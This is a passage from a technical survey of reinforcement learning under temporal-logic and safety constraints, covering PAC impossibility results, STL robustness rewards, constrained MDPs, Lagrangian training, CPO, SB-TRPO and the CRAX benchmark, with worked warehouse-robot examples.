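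Until the robot leaves g for the first time, its observations are the same in both environments, so the algorithm can only guess. In at least one of them, it will return a bad policy at least half the time. The chance of seeing no exit from g in N steps is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the overall chance of failure is at least half of that. To keep it below δ, the algorithm needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

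With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 steps if p is 0.001, and 1.6 million if p is 0.000001. The environments have three states and two actions whatever p is, so no number of steps calculated from their size is enough for every p. A simulator that can start from any state doesn't help.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary by labelling the states differently and adding more states where necessary. For G ¬zone, the dead end q is the forbidden zone. For GF charger, g and h have chargers but q doesn't.

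They also tested several published algorithms, including those of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al., on environments of this kind. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed many more steps to find a near-optimal policy in 90 percent of attempts.

### How a tiny error can ruin the best policy

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements. They also used a three-state example to show how sensitive such requirements are to small changes in the transition probabilities.

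Suppose the warehouse robot stands in a bay beside the forbidden zone and can either wait or dash for a permanently safe area. In the true environment, waiting always keeps it in the bay and dashing always takes it into the zone. The best policy for G ¬zone is therefore to wait forever, which succeeds with probability 1.

Suppose the robot's estimates are off by one in a million, so that it gives each step of waiting a 0.000001 chance of ending in the zone and a dash a 0.000001 chance of reaching safety. Under these estimates, a robot that waits forever is certain to enter the zone eventually, so the best policy is to dash at once. In the true environment, a robot that follows this policy enters the zone every time. Any error above zero gives the same result.

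In this example, even the best policy in the estimated model succeeds only once in a million runs. Alur and colleagues' impossibility proof uses a pair of environments without this peculiarity. In each, the robot can stay where it is or move permanently to a second place. One place is safe, and in the other the robot has a tiny probability of slipping into the zone at each step. Choosing the safe place succeeds with probability 1 and choosing the other succeeds with probability 0, but the robot can't tell them apart until it slips.

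Tiny probabilities matter here, as on the edge route, because the run is endless. A robot that stays safe with probability 0.999999 at each step has about a 37 percent chance of staying safe for a million steps and no chance of staying safe forever.

A discounted return hardly changes when a policy has a tiny chance of violating a safety requirement at each step. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step until it first enters the zone and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.99. A perfectly safe policy has a return of 100, and one that slips into the zone with probability 0.000001 per step has an expected return of about 99.99. An algorithm that tolerates an error of 0.1 in the return may output either policy, although the first satisfies G ¬zone (never enter the zone) with certainty and the second with probability zero. Raising γ to 0.999999 would expose this slip, because the slip would then halve the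 expected return. But a slip probability of one in a billion would still lower it by only 0.1 percent.

### Knowing the smallest probability

The designer can restore the guarantee by supplying a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) attributes the impossibility result mainly to the lack of such a bound. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If an action can lead into the zone, the chance that it never does so in 688 tries is less than one in a thousand. After 688 tries without entering the zone, the algorithm can therefore rule out that possibility with 99.9% confidence. With a lower bound of one in a million, it would need about 6.9 million tries.

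Once the algorithm knows which transitions are possible, it can find the regions of the product MDP where the robot can satisfy the formula with certainty, even without the exact probabilities. The robot then only has to reach one of these regions, and sufficiently small errors in the probabilities only slightly change its chance of doing so.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes instead that the designer knows a "recurrence time" T. Under any fixed policy, a robot eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. With probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state in such a set twice, which is enough to determine what the robot will do forever.

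Their algorithm treats any action it has tried too few times as if it led to certain success, which makes the robot try it. After enough tries, the algorithm uses the observed frequencies instead. It stops when the current policy can no longer reach an insufficiently tested action within T steps. The number of steps needed grows roughly as

|S|³ · |A| · T³ / ε⁴,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is polynomial, but it can still be huge. Perez and colleagues tested a small grid in which the robot had to keep visiting two cells without getting stuck in a trap. The product MDP had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula requires about 71 million tries of an action in a given state before the algorithm trusts its estimates. At one action per second, a physical robot would need more than two years for a single action in a single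 state.

The simulation took about 40 minutes. The formal guarantee was only that the policy's satisfaction probability would be within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best possible, but every policy Perez and colleagues observed was optimal. They conclude that far fewer tries may be enough in practice.

A designer who doesn't know T can calculate an upper bound from the smallest transition probability. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the robot must make a series of unlikely moves through every state. For the grid, which has 12 states and a smallest transition probability of 0.2, it gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps.

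Another option is to assume that the runs that reach the goal take at most L steps on average. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction L/H of those runs take more than H steps. Stopping every run after 2L/ε steps therefore lowers the probability of reaching the goal by at most ε/2. With L = 100 and ε = 0.05, the cutoff is 4,000 steps. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) bases its learning method for games on a quantity of this kind, the expected conditional distance.

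Majumdar and colleagues measure performance during training by regret, the total shortfall in satisfaction probability over all episodes. Given a known lower bound on the transition probabilities, their algorithm keeps regret roughly proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes halve the average shortfall. The designer can stop training when the bound on this average is low enough. On a small grid, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than Perez and colleagues' method. But the regret bound depends on the same worst-case series of unlikely moves, so it can also be enormous.

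### Knowing which transitions are possible

Sometimes the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. A floor plan might show that the robot can slip into the zone from the edge route but not from the clear route. The clear route is then the right choice for G ¬zone, even if the slip probability on the edge route is too small to measure.

This knowledge isn't always enough. Suppose a machine eventually sends the robot to either the charger or a dead end, but does so only once in a million steps on average. Even if the designer knows that both outcomes are possible, the robot has to wait about a million steps to see one of them, and it needs many such observations to estimate the odds. An early PAC algorithm for LTL, which Fu and Topcu published in 2014, therefore relies on a time horizon as well as the known transitions. The designer also has to be right, because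 the guarantee no longer holds if the robot can slip from the clear route after all.

### Convergence without a deadline

An algorithm doesn't need such knowledge if it doesn't have to finish by a set time. Le and colleagues proved that an algorithm can converge to the best satisfaction probability for every LTL formula, a question Alur and colleagues had left open. Their algorithm translates the formula into an average reward, then solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

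*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result without rewards. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and uses the same number as its tolerance and failure probability. Eventually the assumption is correct and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then on, any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. Le and colleagues' theorem also gives optimal policies from some point on, although Palasamudram and colleagues present their own result as stronger. The 2026 paper adds that the stage at which this happens depends directly on properties of the environment.

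The robot can't tell when it has reached that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues calculate a smallest possible gap between policies. This gap is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴ for 12 states, four actions and probabilities that are multiples of 1/5, and the tolerance doesn't fall below it until stage 343.

In practice, the algorithm found good policies much sooner. Across nine standard benchmarks, the learned policy's success rate settled at a median of stage 2. In one benchmark, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best success rate began to converge only around stage 16, so it had found an optimal policy long before it could show that the policy was close to optimal. But another benchmark, Zeroconf, was not a demanding test, because the best possible success rate was zero.

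### Robots with finite missions

The impossibility theorems apply to runs that never end, but real missions are finite. If the warehouse robot has to stay out of the zone for a shift of 10,000 steps, the requirement is finitary, and a one-in-a-million chance of slipping at each step lowers the probability of meeting it by about 1 percentage point. The algorithm can therefore safely miss events that are rare enough.

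A finite horizon also has drawbacks. The best action may depend on how many steps remain, so the policy may need a step counter, which can multiply the number of states by up to 10,000. The requirement also doesn't cover what happens after the shift, so a policy that satisfies it may leave the robot rolling towards the zone at the last step.

Testing a finished policy is easier than learning one. If the robot completes 299 independent shifts without entering the zone, the designer can be 95 percent confident that it fails in less than 1 percent of shifts, as long as conditions stay the same. The number of shifts needed doesn't depend on the size of the warehouse or its smallest transition probability, but it grows as the allowed failure rate shrinks. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such shifts.

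The theorems also describe the worst case over all environments. Alur and colleagues point out that existing algorithms often work well, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. However, most of the positive results assume a finite number of fully observable states, which physical robots rarely have.

A PAC guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm returns, so the robot may still break the requirement during training. In Alur and colleagues' example with two places to stay, the robot can learn which one is unsafe only by slipping into the zone. This is harmless in a simulator but could cause harm in an aisle where people work.

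## Does rewarding how well a formula is satisfied remove the conflict?

With a true-or-false requirement, a run that misses the goal by a centimetre scores the same as one in which the robot never moves. Signal temporal logic has a finer measure called robustness, which is the margin by which a run meets or misses the requirement. If the robot receives this margin as its reward, any run with a positive score meets the requirement. But reinforcement learning maximises the average score over many runs, and the policy with the highest average isn't always the one that meets the requirement most often.

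### How to calculate robustness

The robustness of a single inequality is the amount by which it holds. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle, its score is 0.2 at a distance of 0.7 metres and −0.1 at 0.4 metres. The score of a longer formula follows from these rules:

- "Not φ": the score of φ with its sign reversed.
- "φ and ψ": the smaller of the two scores.
- "φ or ψ": the larger of the two scores.
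- "Always φ": the smallest score of φ in the time window.
- "Eventually φ": the largest score of φ in the time window.
- "φ until ψ": for each step in the window, take the smaller of ψ's score at that step and φ's lowest score up to then. The result is the largest of these values.

Suppose a robot must keep 0.5 metres from an obstacle throughout a five-step path and come within 0.3 metres of a goal at some point:

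G[0,4](obstacle distance ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,4](goal distance ≤ 0.3).

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle (m) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Obstacle margin | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Goal margin | −2.7 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The "always" part scores 0.2, the smallest obstacle margin, and the "eventually" part scores 0.1, the largest goal margin. The whole formula scores the smaller of the two, 0.1, so the run meets the requirement. It would still meet it if every distance in the table were wrong by up to 0.09 metres. If the robot had stopped for good at step 3, the score would have been −0.4.

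### What partial credit gains

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared this score with a plain true-or-false reward. A simulated robot on a small grid had to enter both a blue and a green region every 4 time units, over an interval of 12 units. After 1,200 training runs, the policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula in every test run, and the policy trained on the true-or-false reward never did. The true-or-false reward gave no credit for runs that almost satisfied the formula, so the search was essentially random until a run succeeded.

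On an easier task, both policies succeeded every time after 300 training runs. Jones and colleagues point out that with unlimited training, the true-or-false reward would lead to a satisfaction probability at least as high as the robustness reward would. The gain in their experiment was therefore faster learning. Robustness is also useful when no policy can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of zero, but the one with the highest robustness comes closest to satisfying the formula.

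Li and colleagues applied the idea to a physical robot in 2016. To avoid setting a deadline for every part of a task, as STL would have required, they defined truncated LTL, which scores finite runs of any length. Baxter, a two-armed research robot, had to put a piece of bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm to avoid the table and the toaster, keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot, and keep the gripper open from the next step on. Training took 80 rounds of 10 runs, with each run lasting about six seconds. The robot then succeeded in all 10 test trials.

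With a hand-written reward, Baxter never learned when to open its gripper. Better weights might have worked, since the reward had three to tune and an exhaustive search wasn't feasible on the real robot. Truncated LTL has its own limits, and was one of the scores that failed on recurring tasks in the CyclER experiments.

### A higher average with more violations

Suppose policy A always meets a requirement with a margin of 0.1 metres. Policy B has a margin of 1.0 metres in 90 percent of runs and misses by 0.1 metres in the other 10 percent. Their expected robustness is

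A: 0.1
B: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.89.

A robot that maximises expected robustness will choose B, although A satisfies the formula with probability 1 and B with probability only 0.9. If B succeeds with probability q, its expected robustness is 1.1q − 0.1, which exceeds A's 0.1 whenever q is above about 0.18. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, give this kind of case as their reason for maximising satisfaction probability instead.

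The disagreement arises from averaging over random outcomes. If nothing is random, including the starting position, each policy produces a single run. If any of these runs satisfies the formula with positive robustness, the run with the highest robustness also satisfies it.

A designer could cap the score at 0.1, so that larger margins add nothing. B's average would fall to 0.08, and A would score higher. But the size of each failure would still matter. With this cap, a policy that fails in 10 percent of runs by 5 metres averages −0.41, while one that fails in 20 percent of runs by 0.1 metres averages 0.06. The owner may well prefer the second policy, but it satisfies the formula less often. Keeping only the sign of the score would rank policies by how often they satisfy the formula, but it would also remove the partial credit.

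Jones and colleagues offer a proof that the two objectives agree under certain conditions:

- The formula has the form "eventually ψ", with a time limit.
- Each state of the MDP records the regions that the robot has recently passed through, and every movement that fits the record satisfies ψ, or none does.
- Robustness has an upper and a lower bound.
- The closer a state is to satisfying ψ, or the deeper it lies among the states that do, the more likely it is to exceed any given margin (or at least no less likely).

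The proof also relies on an assumption that these conditions don't guarantee. It lets the satisfaction probability p change while the average margins stay the same. If successful runs have an average margin of M and failed runs miss by an average of m, the expected robustness is

pM − (1 − p)m = p(M + m) − m,

which does rise with p. But M and m can differ between policies. Suppose policy A always stops 0.1 metres inside a small goal region. Policy B heads for a larger region and usually gets 1 metre inside, but sometimes stops 0.1 metres short. This example appears to meet all the stated conditions, and the two objectives still disagree. The result is more secure where every policy has similar margins when it succeeds and when it fails.

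### Bottlenecks, units, memory and smoothing

The five-step path has ten margins, but only the last goal margin determines its score. The robot could pass the obstacle at twice the distance without raising its score. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the robot works on whichever part of the task is limiting the score. Relying on one margin can also hide progress. If the robot comes 0.1 metres too close to the obstacle at the start, its score can't rise above −0.1, so reaching the goal scores no higher than missing it by 0.05 metres.

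Balakrishnan and Deshmukh observed in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019) that a score that arrives only at the end of a run also rewards every state in the run equally. They instead scored a short sliding window, which was 15 steps long in a task where a cart had to balance a pole. This gives the robot earlier feedback, but the score can't reflect anything outside the window.

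Units cause a different problem. Baxter's gripper position ran from 0 to 100, while its arm position was in metres. A gripper error of 5 units would score −5 and an arm error of 0.3 metres would score −0.3, so the robot could improve the minimum of the two scores only by correcting the gripper. If the designer expressed the gripper position as a fraction, the same gripper error would score −0.05, and the arm would determine the minimum. This change of units would not affect which runs satisfy the formula. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's score by hand.

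The score also depends on the past, so the policy needs some memory. Jones and colleagues added the last few regions the robot visited to the state. With 100 regions and a memory of four steps, there are up to 100 million sequences, although many are impossible because the robot can only move to neighbouring regions. This approach is impractical for "recharge within every 90 steps", even though a single timer would be enough to track whether a recharge was due.

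Finally, methods that follow the slope of the score often replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations. A common substitute for the maximum of n values is

(1/k) · log(exp(kx₁) + … + exp(kxₙ)),

where k controls the sharpness. Suppose a robot misses its goal by 0.1 metres at each of five steps. The true score for "eventually reach the goal" is −0.1, but with k = 10 the approximation gives about +0.06, so a failed run looks successful. For "always", the corresponding approximation errs in the other direction and can make a successful run look like a failure. Raising k to 100 gives −0.08, which has the right sign. But the function is then so close to the ordinary maximum that a single moment again dominates whenever the values differ much.

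### Recent methods

Most methods from 2025 and 2026 give the robot feedback at every step and a compact record of the past. They differ in how closely the resulting reward still matches the formula.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses the problems of units and memory. It uses a version of LTL for finite runs and scores every basic fact on a common scale from 0 to 1. A monitor stores the lowest and highest scores so far and gives the formula's current value as the reward at each step. For a cart that must balance a pole, "balanced" scores 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at the permitted limit. The score for "at the goal" is the fraction of the distance covered.

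These scores are comparable, but they no longer show whether the formula is true. For example, a cart scores 0.5 for being halfway to the goal. The monitor treats safety formulas more strictly, because a violation blocks all later reward from every formula. But the robot keeps the reward it received before the violation, so it loses less reward if the violation comes late.

Adalat and Belardinelli tested 12 simulated environments. In Acrobot, where the robot swings up a two-link pendulum, average task completion over the course of training was 94.8 percent with graded scores, 4.8 percent with true-or-false scores and 99.1 percent with the environment's own hand-written reward. On the Frozen Lake grid, it was 59.0 percent with graded scores and 62.2 percent with true-or-false scores, although the paper states that graded scores consistently match or beat true-or-false ones. Task completion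 differs from satisfying the formula. For the cart, it averaged the balance and goal measures, so a robot could score well without ever reaching the goal.

**Scheduled subgoals.** In *TGPO* (2025), Meng, Chen and Fan address the lack of feedback during long tasks. If a robot must visit A and B within 160 steps, their method proposes a time for each, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B. The robot earns reward for approaching the current subgoal and for reaching each one on schedule. A network trained to predict future reward helps choose the schedule. The robot's state includes the time, its progress through the subgoals and a record of any violations.

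The method satisfied 86.5 percent of test cases with a simulated quadrotor and 61.6 percent with a four-legged "ant" robot. Most competing methods stayed below 10 percent on both, even though they had ten attempts per case and TGPO had one. Meng and colleagues also removed parts of the reward in a simple environment where a point moves across a plane:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness at the end of the run | 11.7% |
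| The same, plus a penalty for violations | 46.9% |
| The same, plus reward for approaching the subgoal | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from terms other than robustness. These terms have weights, so the break-even problem returns. Reaching a subgoal adds 20 to the reward, while breaking a constraint subtracts between 1.5 and 3.5 for each remaining step. Near the end of a run, the robot can gain more from reaching a subgoal than it loses by breaking a constraint to get there. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. It also doesn't cover "or" or "always eventually", so it can't handle "recharge within every 90 steps".

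**A moving safe region.** Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, remove the need for memory in another way. Before training, they turn the formula into a "spatiotemporal tube", a region that moves and changes size over time. Any run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula, so the policy needs only the robot's current state and the time. In the version with a round tube, the reward at each step is proportional to

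tube radius − distance from the tube's centre.

Jagabathula and colleagues trained a wheeled Turtlebot robot, a cart with a swinging pole, and a simulated spacecraft. The Turtlebot had to stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds, reach another between 33 and 35 seconds, and avoid two obstacles. The paper shows successful runs but gives no success rates. The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds before returning. They count this recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down outside the tube, but acknowledge that even a brief exit could cause a collision.

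The reward can favour such exits because it is summed over time. Suppose the tube has a radius of 0.5 metres. A robot that spends 19 steps at the centre and one step 0.3 metres outside the tube earns 19 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 9.2. A robot that stays 0.4 metres from the centre for all 20 steps never leaves the tube but earns only 2.0. Policies A and B showed the same problem, with an average over runs instead of steps.

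Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai translate the STL formula into an automaton with a clock. Their reward machine starts another timer whenever a new deadline begins, so the policy can track several deadlines without storing the whole run. The robot earns reward in accepting states, much as in the two-discount-factor method for LTL. To encourage wider margins, the machine treats each measurement as slightly noisy, so a robot near the edge of a region counts as partly outside and can permanently lose some of its reward, even if it never leaves.

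Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, including a balancing cart and several robot arms, and removed each environment's own reward. The robot had to visit a target on the right and then one on the left while staying within outer limits. A harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either target. They report success rates at or near 100 percent on the harder task. Policies trained on robustness did much worse once the deadline applied, although some had access to the previous 500 observations. Because the comparison changed both the reward and the form of memory, it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to robustness.

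The paper also proves that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee is narrow because it doesn't cover tasks such as "visit the right target, then the left". In that task, the robot receives no reward until it has visited both targets, and discounting then keeps its return below 1.

### Adding a task reward back

The four methods above have no task reward separate from the formula, so their experiments don't test what happens when a robot can earn more reward by violating the formula.

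Suppose the warehouse owner adds robustness to the delivery reward. Over a shift, the robot maximises

deliveries + λ · robustness of G ¬zone.

The clear route stays 1 metre from the zone, the edge route passes within 0.1 metres of it, and the through route goes 1 metre inside. In 1,000 steps, these routes allow about 100, 143 and 167 deliveries respectively. The clear route has a higher total than the through route if λ is above about 33, and than the edge route if λ is above about 48.

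Unlike the fixed penalty for entering the zone, this weight doesn't have to grow as slips become rarer, because the robot loses reward for being close to the zone on the edge route even when it doesn't slip. However, the robot would also avoid an edge route with no risk, giving up 43 deliveries without raising the satisfaction probability.

The necessary weight also grows with the length of the shift, because deliveries add up over time while the robustness of an "always" formula is a single minimum. In 10,000 steps, the edge route allows about 430 more deliveries than the clear route, but the difference in robustness is still at most about 1 metre if slips are shallow, so the weight must be about ten times larger.

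*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) keeps hand-set rewards and uses STL formulas to decide when the robot receives them. This works well when the formula corrects a fault in training. In one task, a cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B while balancing a pole. It earned 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B, but some policies settled in A and earned a total of about 800. With an added formula that detects when the cart has been stuck on A's side for 300 steps and ends the run, all ten training attempts reached about 3,000.

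In a highway task used by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, a simulated car had to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right-hand lane. They acknowledge that these goals often compete, and they balance them by tuning the rewards and penalties. When they changed the penalty for staying out of the right-hand lane, the share of runs that satisfied the right-lane formula also changed.

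## How can the requirement be put ahead of the reward in the learning problem?

A designer can score the requirement and the reward separately, then define the learning problem by how the two rank. The usual choices are a limit on expected cost, a minimum probability of satisfying the requirement, and strict priority for the requirement. If the designer instead adds a penalty or a robustness term to the delivery reward, the result is a single number, and enough deliveries can make up for any finite loss.

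### A limit, a probability or a strict order

Suppose the warehouse robot works a shift of 700 steps and must stay out of the forbidden zone throughout. On the edge route, it slips into the zone on one trip in 1,000.

| Policy for the shift | Deliveries | Expected entries | Chance of no entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear route | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge route for 10 trips, then clear route | 73 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
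| Edge route | 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Through route | 116 | 116 | 0 |

A constrained MDP adds a cost function to the MDP, which here assigns a cost of 1 to each entry. The robot maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. The edge route is the best of these four policies when d = 0.1.

A chance constraint sets a minimum satisfaction probability instead. If the minimum is 0.99, the robot can make ten trips on the edge route. Under strict priority, also called lexicographic order, the robot first maximises the satisfaction probability and uses the reward only to break ties between policies, so it takes the clear route.

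Two robots can have the same expected cost but very different probabilities of satisfying the requirement. A robot that commits one violation in every episode has an expected cost of 1, and so does a robot that commits 100 violations in 1 percent of episodes and none in the rest. The first robot never satisfies the requirement, while the second satisfies it in 99 percent of episodes.

A cost limit can bound the probability of failure. Every failed episode contains at least one violation, so the chance of failure is never higher than the expected number of violations. A limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees that the robot satisfies the requirement with at least 99 percent probability, but a limit of 1 or more guarantees nothing. Discounting weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted cost, so a robot could commit one such violation in every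 episode and stay within the 0.01 limit.

The two measures agree when the limit is exactly zero. Costs are never negative, so their average is zero only if violations have probability zero. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this fact to apply constrained methods to requirements that must never fail. They regard limits above zero as suitable for wear or battery use, but not for collisions with people.

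A chance constraint discourages only the robot's first entry into the zone in each shift. After that, the shift has failed and further entries can't lower the satisfaction probability, so the best policy takes the through route for the rest of the shift. Strict priority has the same effect if only the formula ranks above the reward. A limit on expected cost still counts every later entry.

### Why a limit differs from a penalty

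A constrained MDP can make the robot mix the edge and clear routes in the proportion the owner was willing to tolerate, which no penalty could do. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a small example of the difference, described here with two rooms.

In the left room, a robot can stay for a reward of 0 or move to the right room for a reward of 1. Moving also lowers a second score by 1. In the right room, it can only stay, which adds 1 to both the reward and the second score. Only the first step counts, and the average second score must not fall below 0.

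Suppose the robot starts in the left room with probability 0.75. If it always moves right, the second score averages −0.5 and breaks the limit. If it never moves, it meets the limit but earns an average reward of only 0.25. Under the best policy, the robot moves right with probability 1/3, which gives an average second score of 0 and an average reward of 0.5. If the robot instead starts in the left room with probability 0.6, the best probability of moving is 2/3.

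In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Here the best policy is random and depends on where the robot is likely to start. A problem with n cost limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, but Szepesvári notes that random choices are hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people expect an explanation for each action. Ruling them out makes the problem harder. Checking whether any deterministic memoryless policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

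If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a linear program can solve the constrained problem exactly. Its unknowns are the discounted shares of time x(s, a) that the robot spends taking action a in state s. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and the policy follows from

probability of a in s = x(s, a) / (sum of x(s, b) over all actions b).

A learning robot doesn't have the transition probabilities and needs another method.

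### Lagrangian training

The most common method turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. With expected return R, expected cost C and limit d, each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate R and C.
2. Change the policy slightly to increase R − λC.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(C − d), or with 0 if that is negative, where η is a small step size.

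Suppose the warehouse robot can choose between the edge and clear routes, the owner tolerates one entry per 10,000 trips, and λ starts at 0. The robot takes the edge route, and makes ten times as many entries as the owner tolerates, until λ passes the break-even value of 300.

Then the robot switches to the clear route, its cost falls to zero, and λ starts to fall. Once λ drops below 300, the robot returns to the edge route. The average cost over training may be close to the limit, but the designer deploys a single policy, which may be one that takes the edge route and exceeds the limit.

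Training on the combined reward with the ideal λ can still produce a policy that breaks the limit, because at λ = 300 every mixture of the two routes earns the same. Szepesvári calls the mistake of relying on this method the "scalarization fallacy". Gradual updates can avoid the problem if λ changes much faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy had to choose the first action with a probability of at least 0.5. That probability settled at 0.5 when λ changed much faster than the policy, but kept swinging between its extremes when λ changed more slowly than the policy.

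According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers that used two update speeds used the version that oscillated. The better version also oscillated and converged slowly, even on this tiny problem, and he knew of no complete proof that it works in general.

If the limit is zero, λ can never come down, because the cost can't fall below zero. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on λ's starting value. If it starts too low, the policy may remain unsafe, and if it starts too high, the robot may never learn the task.

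### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every update within the limit. Each update works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to it would affect return and cost.
2. Consider only new policies inside a "trust region", whose action probabilities are close to the current ones.
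3. Among those with an estimated cost within the limit, choose the one with the highest estimated return.
4. If there are none, make a recovery step, which lowers the cost as much as possible and ignores the return.

CPO can still violate the limit during training. The first policy is usually unsafe, and CPO may need several recovery steps to bring the cost within the limit. Later updates rely on estimates from a limited number of runs, which are accurate only for small changes to the policy. If violations are rare, a batch of runs may contain none, and the estimated cost of an unsafe policy is then zero. Because of these errors, the final policy may also violate the limit.

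Recovery can also make the robot lose much of its reward. Suppose a room contains both a prize and a hazard, and an untrained robot enters it half the time. The best policy always enters and takes the prize. But entering less often also reduces contact with the hazard, because the robot still touches it on some visits. The trust region doesn't allow an update to cut an action's probability straight to zero, so if the limit on contact is zero, CPO never leaves recovery. Wagner and colleagues prove that in such a case the robot never becomes more likely to enter the room than it was before training, so it earns at most half of the possible reward.

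### SB-TRPO

In each update, Wagner and colleagues' own method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, calculates the step that would raise the return most and the step that would lower the cost most. It then blends the two, using as much of the reward step as possible while still achieving a fraction β of the largest available cost reduction. They set β to 0.75.

Suppose the cost step would lower the cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1. The blend must lower the cost by 1.5, so the cost step needs a weight of (1 + 1.5)/(1 + 2), or about 0.83, and the reward step gets the remaining 0.17.

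In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of this update converges to the lowest possible cost and, among policies with that cost, to the highest return. Each update trades cost off against reward, but in the limit cost has strict priority. The practical version replaces exact values with estimates and has no such guarantee.

Wagner and colleagues compared it with ten other methods in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. They gave every method a cost limit of zero and 20 million training steps. In the Circle and Goal tasks below, a wheeled "car" or a simple "point" robot must avoid hazards, while in Hopper Velocity a one-legged robot must obey a speed limit. Each cell gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the average reward, where an episode with a violation counts as zero.

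| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Car Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99%; 7.5 | 68%; 1.6 | 66%; 1.4 | 100%; 860 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86%; 7.5 | 47%; 1.3 | 45%; 1.2 | 58%; 510 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81%; 11 | 79%; 0.09 | 75%; 0.23 | 60%; 72 |
| CPO | 99%; 0.96 | 86%; −1.3 | 82%; −0.73 | 100%; 880 |

CPO was the safest of these four methods on the Goal tasks, but its reward there was negative. SB-TRPO earned a useful reward but violated the requirement in about a third of episodes. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when the robot is in use.

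The results also include a task on which expected cost and satisfaction probability rank two methods differently. With a swimming robot, SB-TRPO had a higher average cost than a method called CUP, 0.87 against 0.14, but it completed 98 percent of episodes without a violation, compared with 90 percent for CUP. The costs varied widely between runs, so the size of the cost difference is uncertain.

Raising the limit to 15 made the competing methods much less safe on the easier tasks without raising their reward substantially. On the harder tasks, they gained a little reward and lost more safety.

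### What the CRAX benchmark counts as safe

Most experiments use a cost limit well above zero. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks, each with three difficulty levels. In one task, a humanoid had to move forward under a low ceiling, and in another, a spider-like robot had to walk with some of its legs off the ground. They called a policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. In tasks where each violation adds 1 to the cost, a policy could break the rule 24 times in every episode and still count as safe.

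Each method had 500 million training steps. The table covers all 24 combinations of task and level and includes PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, for comparison.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 96% | 2 |
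| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier more responsively | 79% | 1 |
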